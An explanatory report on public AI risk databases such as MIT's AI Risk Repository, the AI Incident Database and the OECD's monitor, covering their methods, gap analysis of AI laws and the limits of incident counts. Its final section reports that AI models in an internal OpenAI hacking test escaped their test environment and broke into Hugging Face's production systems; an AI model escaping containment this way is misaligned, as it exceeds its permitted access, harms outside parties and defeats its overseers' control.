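# Public AI Risk Databases: How Governments, Companies and Researchers Use Them

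## What is a public AI risk database, and which ones are in use?

A public AI risk database is a free, shared collection of things that have gone wrong, or could go wrong, with artificial intelligence. Universities, non-profit organisations and intergovernmental bodies run the best-known ones. Governments use them to look for risks that their laws do not cover, companies use them to list the risks they face, and researchers use them as data. The non-profit AI Incident Database cites US aviation and road-crash records as precedents, on the reasoning that developers who can look up past failures may avoid repeating them.

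Two kinds of public AI risk database are in wide use. Risk repositories collect possible harms from published literature, while incident databases collect reported events in which an AI system is said to have caused or nearly caused harm. The same danger can appear in both. For example, a repository would list the risk that an AI system gives people false information, and an incident database would include Air Canada's chatbot misinforming a bereaved passenger about fares in November 2022.

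A vulnerability catalogue is a related resource that lists weaknesses in AI systems themselves. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records flaws in AI models and systems, while ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, describes the techniques that attackers use against them. A known weakness may not have harmed anyone. *Position* (2024), a paper calling for a standard way to report AI security incidents, notes that it is often unclear whether attackers have exploited a well-known vulnerability in practice.

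### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland built the best-known risk repository because the literature on AI risk had no common vocabulary. For example, some writers use "privacy" when discussing models that leak their training data, while others use it when discussing government surveillance (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Risk Repository*).

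The team began with a systematic review, a literature search under rules fixed in advance. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. Those searches, plus documents found through citations and expert advice, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers read titles and abstracts using ASReview, software that learns from the reviewers' choices and moves likely matches up the queue. They stopped after 7,945 records and left the rest unread. When they applied their stopping rules, only three of the four key papers they knew should appear had surfaced, and the fourth was several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different model, which brought it up within two records. In all, 43 documents qualified for the review.

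To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks across several sectors. The team left out anything not in English and papers on a single industry or type of risk, so a hospital looking for risks specific to medical diagnosis will find little that addresses them directly.

Five researchers then copied the risks into a spreadsheet, keeping the wording of the source and noting the page. The team sorted the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They tried to fit the risks into an existing classification, changed the categories to account for those that didn't fit, and tried again. They ended up with two taxonomies because some source documents explained how risks arise, while others listed the harms that follow.

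The Causal Taxonomy grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It asks three questions about each risk:

- Entity: does a human or an AI system cause it?
- Intent: is the harm an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does it arise before or after deployment?

Each question also has the answer "other", for risks that fall between the options or that the source describes too vaguely to classify. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that separating human from AI causes is a simplification, since many harms come from the two interacting. Of the risks they could code, they attributed 42% to AI and 38% to humans, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

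The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the harm they cause. It started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Many entries on system safety, security attacks and competition between developers did not fit those areas, so the revised version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains, in short |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
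| 2. Privacy & security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental damage |
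| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The published paper numbers cyberattacks 4.2 and fraud 4.3, but the repository's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses these numbers. Matching subdomains by name instead of number avoids this mismatch when joining datasets.

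Users get a spreadsheet with one risk per row. The next table shows the fields for a real entry, a privacy risk from the Weidinger taxonomy. The entry's domain follows from the definition of subdomain 2.1. For the causal fields, the table lists the options a coder can choose from. For a chatbot that recites a stranger's address from its training data, a coder would most naturally choose "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment".

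| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Weidinger and colleagues, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, 2022 |
| Risk category | Information Hazards |
| Risk subcategory | "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" |
| Evidence | The source's own description, with page number |
| Entity | Human, AI or other |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional or other |
| Timing | Pre-deployment, post-deployment or other |
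| Domain | 2. Privacy & security |
| Subdomain | 2.1, the loss of privacy through obtaining, leaking or inferring sensitive information |

The repository has more than doubled since its release. The first version, in August 2024, held 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists three additions: 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. Version 4, released in December 2025, has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and the journal *Patterns* published the paper describing it in 2026. Version 4 appears to be current, since an August 2026 index of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's datasets lists no later one. New material now comes mainly from recommendations by experts and the public. The team accepted 22 of 44 recommended documents in the first round but nine of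 78 between March and December 2025, so either its selection has become stricter or the recommendations have become weaker.

The figure of 1,725 counts categories and subcategories as 74 sets of authors wrote them, so a danger that many authors discuss takes up many rows. About 13% of the entries have no domain code, because they were too vague or did not describe a risk. The repository has no column for likelihood or severity, so a user cannot tell from it whether a risk is remote or already common. A single reviewer usually did the coding, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the same risks in the same way. This matters more to someone comparing percentages between categories than to someone browsing for ideas.

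### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and human editors decide how to handle it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; second version, October 2026) describes their rules.

AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes the word "alleged" because editors record what public sources report and do not judge whether each claim is true.

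Before opening a new record, an editor checks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. The AI doesn't count as a cause if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. For example, if a company's AI project exposes staff data through ordinary faulty access settings, the editor leaves the case out because the AI did not help cause the leak.

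Under the rule on near misses, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked. A paper showing that an attack on some type of model is possible in theory is recorded as an "issue", AIID's term for a potential harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

AIID also separates reports, which are source documents, from incidents, which are the events they describe. Ten articles about one crash count as ten reports and one incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, Atherton and McGregor would have the editor attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident record. Each record has a short neutral description, a date and the names of the alleged developer, deployer, harmed party and system.

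*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 added in three months. The true count may be slightly lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicate records. Anyone can submit an incident, but a few people do most of the work. AIID's contributor table credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total; the next named person has 93.

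### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIM's stated aims at launch were to give policymakers real-time evidence and to prepare for a common incident reporting system. Software finds the cases in the news, with no editor choosing them.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps, in use since November 2024:

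1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups those about the same happening into "events" and passes on the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the majority prevails. If an event starts out as an incident but two of its three articles read as hazards, it becomes a hazard.
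4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as country, severity and type of harm. It works from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
5. To catch repeats, the software finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belongs with the new event.

AIM collects articles about an event for four days after it happens, and is likely to record later coverage as a separate event. The OECD does not check the news reports for accuracy.

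The OECD counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system actually leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. On a strict reading, a near miss is therefore a hazard for the OECD but an incident for AIID.

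The automatic labels do not always follow that reading. In December 2026 AIM listed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, even though nobody lost anything. Bank staff and police had stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a fraudster who used AI-generated pictures. The hazard category also includes public statements. Entries from the same week include a warning by the investor Jaan Tallinn that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction, and a speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6. AIID's editors would normally leave out a forecast like Tallinn's.

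These choices account for much of the difference in size. In spring 2026 AIID had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December AIM had about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined, up from roughly 18,935 on the OECD's site around 10 November, an increase of close to 28 a day. The OECD's methodology page gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another, and the recent growth fits the higher figure.

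A smaller project, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has a wider scope. Its collection began in 2019 and covers public disputes about a technology as well as harmful events.

### One event in two databases

The Air Canada case is in both AIID and AIM. A passenger, Jake Moffatt, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, got a wrong answer and overpaid. A Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The table shows the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* beside the OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024).

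| Field | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 November 2022 | 15 February 2024 |
| Summary | Tribunal reportedly ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 after its chatbot allegedly misinformed a customer | Chatbot gave wrong fare information; tribunal held the airline responsible |
| Developer and deployer | Air Canada and its website chatbot (alleged) | No separate field |
| Who suffered harm | Jake Moffatt | Consumers |
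| Type of harm or risk | Misinformation; subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information | Economic/property; reputational |
| Cause | Entity: AI. Intent: unintentional. Timing: post-deployment | A paragraph explaining why the event is an incident |
| Setting | No separate field | Travel, leisure and hospitality; customer service; chatbots |
| Sources | Six reports | News articles |
| Who wrote it | A human editor, with machine-made risk codes | Language models |

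The dates are 15 months apart. AIID uses the day of the event, while AIM's date falls in the week when the press covered the ruling. A chart of incidents by year would therefore put this one in 2022 using AIID's data and in 2024 using AIM's. The wording of the AIID record is also more cautious than it needs to be, since Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to state a court's formal finding directly, without "reportedly". But the record names the parties and shows where a reader can check the story, while AIM's labels make it easier to find, for example, every case in the travel industry.

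### Four levels of evidence on use

To say that people "use" a database can mean several things, and four levels help to keep them apart.

Reach means that people visit or download the database, as monthly visitor counts would show. Reference means that a document cites it. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says its resources are cited in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some 30 governments.

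Incorporation means building a database's content into another document or tool. For example, the AI Incident Database (AIID) took the risk codes in the Air Canada record from MIT's taxonomies. In turn, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that classifies 1,600 incidents from AIID.

Use reaches the decision level when the database changes what someone does. For example, a regulator might add a duty to a draft rule because a repository exposed a gap, and say so in its published reasons. This level is the hardest to establish because it requires a record of why people acted as they did, which visitor counts and citations don't provide.

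## How can a risk database show which risks existing laws and policies miss?

A risk repository can double as a checklist for laws. An analyst reads a set of policy documents with the repository's list of risks in hand and notes which risks none of them deals with. Researchers call this gap analysis, and it takes five steps:

1. Choose the documents. This decides which gaps can appear, since a set of AI laws alone will leave out whatever consumer law or medical regulation already does.
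2. Choose the list of risks and a scoring rule, and keep both fixed for every document.
3. Code the documents, which means recording the risks that each one covers. Some teams give a whole document one score per risk, while others work passage by passage. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), researchers tagged policy texts line by line, flagged doubtful cases for discussion and had an editor check samples. This takes longer, but anyone who doubts a score can look up the words behind it.
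4. Count how many documents cover each risk.
5. Inspect the cells that are empty or nearly so, and find out why.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has three AI policy documents. The first is a law in force that requires hospitals to test diagnostic AI on different groups of patients. The second is a bill that would make banks check for cloned voices before large transfers. The third is a national AI strategy, which is not legally binding.

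An analyst scores each document against four of MIT's risk subdomains, on the same three-point scale as MIT's researchers. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly but gives no specific measures, and 3 means it gives explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

| Document | Unequal performance across groups | Loss of privacy | Fraud and scams | Concentration of power |
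|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital AI Act (in force) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank Fraud Bill (proposed) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| National AI Strategy (not binding) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *Documents that mention the risk* | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| *Documents that score 3* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Privacy ranks first by number of mentions but joint last by number of scores of 3. Fraud's only score of 3 is in a bill that Parliament may never pass. The only detailed measures in force address unequal performance, and they apply just to hospitals, so a bank's credit-scoring model could work worse for some groups without breaching any of the three documents.

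The analyst can conclude that none of these documents mentions concentration of power, but not that the country has no law on the subject, because the set did not include its competition act. The set may also be missing a data-protection act that covers privacy. The table does not show how much harm each risk could do, so the government cannot use it alone to decide which gap to close first.

### The MIT AI Governance Map

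The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* applies this method to more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, explains that AI laws and standards were multiplying while people lacked shared concepts for describing them. The archive includes laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. Most of the documents in the Map are American, and most of the American ones are federal.

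A language model codes the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a 2025 pilot in which the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify over 950 documents. The April 2026 update took the total past 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), and the Map's dashboards now use a copy of AGORA from 23 March 2026. The team also replaced a five-point scale with the three-point one because the three-point scale was more reliable, according to learnbydoingwithsteven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary of the update.

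The reliability of the current coding is hard to judge because neither CSET's account of the pilot nor *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the model and the human reviewers agreed. The latter paper uses the Map's data and calls for more extensive validation. In any case, six documents would be a weak basis for classifying 1,000. The MIT AI Risk Initiative relies on spot checks for now and says that a systematic validation study is under way.

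Using human coders would not by itself settle which risks a law covers, because people who read the law closely can still disagree about which risk a clause addresses. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters each classified the same 87 requirements from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. On one measure of agreement, one pair of raters scored 0.77 and another pair scored 0.46. Readers can't tell from a single model's scores where human raters would disagree.

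The next table lists the five most and five least covered risks in the whole Map, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative ranks them. The counts come from Hung and colleagues, who looked at the collection's 684 US federal documents with major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Of these, with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Most covered* | | |
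| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| *Least covered* | | |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the most and least covered risks is large enough that a fair amount of coding error would not erase it. Regulators already handled most of the well-covered risks, such as data security and privacy, before AI. The thinly covered risks are either new or concern who gains and who loses, which legislators find harder to agree on.

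Governance failure should probably not be in the top group. Under the scoring rules, a document covers this risk only if it explains how oversight might fail, and describing ordinary oversight does not count. The model seems to have confused the two. A note on an earlier dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warns that the model's understanding of the category was too poor to support its high rank. The current page still warns that the model overestimates coverage when a text contains governance language.

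A second problem with labels is that the appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper swaps the definitions of cyberattacks and fraud, the same two risks whose numbers differ between MIT's publications. The counts for these two risks are reversed if the model used the swapped definitions, but correct as reported if the swap is only a printing error.

### When a covered risk has no rule, and an uncovered one does

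Federal documents often mention a risk without setting out specific measures to address it. Almost half of the 684 documents mention security weaknesses, but only 22% of those set out specific measures. That share is 16% for competition between AI developers and below 45% for every risk. Hung and colleagues describe documents that direct an agency to plan for security weaknesses but give no criteria for judging the result.

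A top score shows that a document covers a risk in detail, but the document may have no legal force, because the collection includes bills as well as laws. Most of the documents in the Map count as "hard law", meaning they are legally binding or would be if passed. Of these, 44% had been enacted, 43% were defunct and 12% were proposals, according to the learnbydoingwithsteven summary. A defunct bill with three careful pages on fraud would still score 3, though it has no legal effect. Each document also counts once, so a narrow research bill weighs as much as a major executive order.

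Coverage looks much thinner under a stricter scoring rule. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, policies and other governance instruments against 29 risks, from 0 if the instrument ignores the risk to 3 if its provisions have a means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Only about 12 of the 609 scores (2%) were 3s, nearly all of them for two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. One person assigned the scores, so the exact average matters less than the scarcity of 3s.

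An enforceable rule also needs a regulator that enforces it. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* therefore suggests tracking what regulators do, through measures such as the speed of their investigations, their staffing and incidents per hour of use. Gap analysis can't provide these measures because it works from texts.

Empty cells can make legal coverage look worse than it is. AGORA usually leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it. A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake without using any AI statute, so a table of AI laws would have missed the law that applied. Finance and health care seem neglected in the federal documents, but Hung and colleagues point out that both are already heavily regulated. They add that existing rules may still miss some problems that AI brings to these fields, such as decisions that nobody can explain.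 Checking for those gaps requires reading the banking and medical rules.

Broad duties cause a similar problem within AI law. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and mitigate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This would cover a diagnostic system that works badly for some patients, but a coder looking for a sentence about unequal performance might still leave the cell blank.

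An analysis built on a database's categories cannot show that laws neglect a risk if the database has no category for it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that the MIT repository has no main category for identity governance, which means controlling the accounts and credentials that AI agents use inside an organisation. Multi-agent risks also lacked a category until MIT added a subdomain for them after the first release, and they are now one of the emptiest rows in the Map.

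### From counting risks to ranking them

MIT's researchers first applied the counting method to the risk frameworks in their own repository. In the 2024 version, the average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. Coverage also varied by domain. FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reports that AI system safety appeared in 76% of frameworks and socioeconomic and environmental harm in 73%. Misinformation appeared in 44% and human-computer interaction in 41%.

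The 34% average does not apply to version 4, which covers more frameworks and has one more subdomain. For version 4, Slattery and colleagues report that AI welfare appears in 3% of frameworks (about two) and multi-agent risks in 7% (about five).

These figures suggest that anyone who relies on a single framework will probably miss whole categories of risk. They are weaker evidence that the field neglects a given risk. At least 23 of the 74 documents in version 4 are specifically about language models or generative AI, and a framework for chatbots need not cover every danger that AI could pose. A risk may also be rare in the literature because it is new, minor or studied by few researchers, and the count can't be used to tell which.

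To find out which risks matter most, the MIT team ran a Delphi study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. After each round, the experts see the group's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and may revise their own answers. This panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

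Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of experts who assessed each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

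The next table sets the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual beside the federal counts from Hung and colleagues.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents that mention it | Of these, with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
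| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

Power centralisation is the clearest candidate for a real gap in the MIT data. The experts thought it about as severe as the other four risks, but only 21 of 684 federal documents mention it and only one describes measures against it. AGORA largely excludes US antitrust law, so the next step would be to check whether that law covers the kinds of power the experts had in mind. The experts gave dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks the highest chances of catastrophe, yet only 6% of the federal documents set out specific measures against dangerous capabilities and 7% against cyberattacks. Some national-security documents may be classified, however, and so missing from the collection.

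The order of the five means little, since their averages differ by only 0.05 points. The margins of error on the catastrophe figures also overlap, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With practical mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Environmental harm also has little coverage in the Map, where two federal documents describe measures for it, although general environmental law again falls outside the collection.

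These percentages are expert opinions and are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to join such a panel. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America. The definition of catastrophe is also loose. It includes either a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths, and the first is a much lower threshold, so two experts could give different answers because one thought about money and the other about lives.

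The ranking also depended on how the question was asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. The study offers no usable ranking for AI welfare, the one risk that no federal document mentions, because its severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems. The researchers also did not ask how easily each risk could be reduced, which a government with a limited budget would want to know before choosing a gap to fill. The ratings are most useful for deciding which empty cells to investigate first.

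### Comparing sectors and companies

Hung and colleagues used the same panel to look for neglected sectors. The experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 to 5. For every pair of sector and risk, Hung and colleagues put the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

gap = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents

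The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance. The rating, a 5, counts as 1, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. To score each sector, the researchers squared its 24 gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Finance had the highest score. In a second version that also took account of how detailed the documents were, finance and health care had the two highest scores.

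The formula subtracts a share of documents from an opinion about vulnerability, and the two have no reason to match. Most sectors have middling or high ratings, and hardly any risk has documents that all mention the same sector, so the rating and the share nearly always differ. Because the formula squares the difference, a sector's score also rises when it gets more attention than its rating suggests. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a rough ranking of sectors, not as a measure of missing regulation.

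*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to companies, searching 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks. A language model coded the passages, and people then checked every combination of company and risk, a check the Governance Map lacks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62%.

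Almost no company acknowledged power centralisation, competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities, three of the five risks that the experts had judged most severe. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged that AI systems might pursue goals of their own. These figures cover only what companies disclosed, which may not match the risks they manage. The sample also leaves out several developers of the most capable systems, because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

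## How far can policymakers rely on incident counts?

Gap analysis cannot show how often a harm occurs, so people in policy debates usually turn to incident counts. The counts they quote most come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It takes its totals from AIID, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Recorded incidents more than doubled in two years, but that does not establish that AI has become more dangerous. Even so, people often cite the series in arguments about safety. For example, *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) interprets the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it.

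The totals also change after publication, because AIID keeps adding incidents to past years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) gave 233 for 2024 and called this a 56.4% increase, which implies that the 2023 count had grown to 149. Comparing 233 with the original 123 would give an increase of 89%. The 2025 total will probably grow too, since late reports have had the least time to arrive.

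Reuel suggests that the 2024 rise reflects wider use of AI, more public awareness and more frequent reporting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the same point more formally. A raw count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure means the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations people had with a chatbot. Suppose people hold 200 million conversations, one in 100,000 causes harm, and the press reports one harm in 1,000. That makes 2,000 harms but only two recorded incidents. The count would double if conversations became twice as likely to cause harm, if people used the chatbot twice as much, or if journalists covered twice as many cases. It would also double if conversations became half as likely to cause harm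 while use quadrupled.

Growth in use could plausibly account for the whole rise in AIID's annual total. In figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT went from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December, while AIID's annual total rose by 55%. Dividing one number by the other would mean little, because AIID covers much more than chatbots.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a sharp increase in both databases, with AIM's monthly count peaking at 435 incidents in January 2026. The two draw on many of the same news stories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. A survey in the same report, which did not depend on the news, gives a more mixed picture. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five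 incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

### What has to happen before an event is counted

An event must pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The table adds invented details to this example to show where such a case could be filtered out.

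| Filter | What must happen | How the credit-scoring case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | Each applicant sees one refusal and cannot see the pattern |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | The bank's letter mentions only a low score |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The bank replaces the model and deletes the old data |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Staff who know about it have signed confidentiality agreements |
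| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper runs the story in a language that AIID's contributors do not read |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The story describes a general trend and no specific event |

The losses multiply from one filter to the next, so if half of all cases survived each of the six filters, only one in 64 would reach the database. Real survival rates are mostly unknown, but research cited by the US Federal Trade Commission gives an idea of one of them. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Companies also miss failures in their own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors,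 reported 38% of incidents.

The filters favour sudden, dramatic harms to people who can make themselves heard in English. A fatal robotaxi crash will almost certainly be recorded, because regulators investigate it and reporters cover it. Bias cases that reach court have a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow harms spread over many people have a low chance, especially in poor or remote places and in industries without a regulator. A government that ranked risks by number of incidents would therefore tend to put robotaxis above credit scoring, even if credit scoring did more harm.

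Which incidents get recorded also depends on a small group of volunteers. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions AIID had received. Most of them submit what they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts. If one contributor set up a new alert for deepfake scams, the count for that category could rise even if the number of scams stayed the same.

Mandatory reporting will not fill these gaps soon. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one is required to combine or publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and neither requires public disclosure.

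### How 77 incidents became three

Events that pass all six filters can still produce a misleading total. Mengesha and colleagues tested this by asking in how many conversations a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, a US user who was thinking about suicide or self-harm. AIM seemed to hold eight relevant incidents for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

Many of the 77 were duplicates. Others were composite stories, which are news reports about a general pattern, such as chatbots responding badly to people in distress. Removing both left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. AIID had fewer matches but, for 2025, more individual cases. Six of its 12 matches concerned particular people, including some who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them. Of the rest, three were safety tests and three were composite stories.

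The next table shows how the trend changes with the counting method. The last row is an estimate from usage data, explained later.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, all matching incidents | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| AIM, individual cases only | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID, all matching incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID, total harms described in those incidents | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
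| Harmful conversations, estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Two composite records produced nearly all of the 5,000-fold jump. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a review of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. Anyone adding up the people affected across AIID should therefore read the largest records first.

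Mengesha and colleagues still regard the databases as a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many cases never enter them. A count is therefore useful for showing that a harm has happened at least a few times, but only if someone reads the records, as the fall from 77 to three shows.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is one example of how the databases handle incidents that start inside AI companies. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. AIID and AIM both recorded the event, but in different ways.

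The AI Incident Database has one record of the Hugging Face intrusion, incident 1604, which has 12 reports attached and is dated 11 July. Its editors inferred the date from Hugging Face's statement that the intruder had moved through the company's systems over the weekend before 16 July. Hugging Face later published exact dates, and according to the timeline in Fortune (2026), the attack ran from 9 to 13 July. The database's date is therefore two days after the attack began, which matters little for an annual count.

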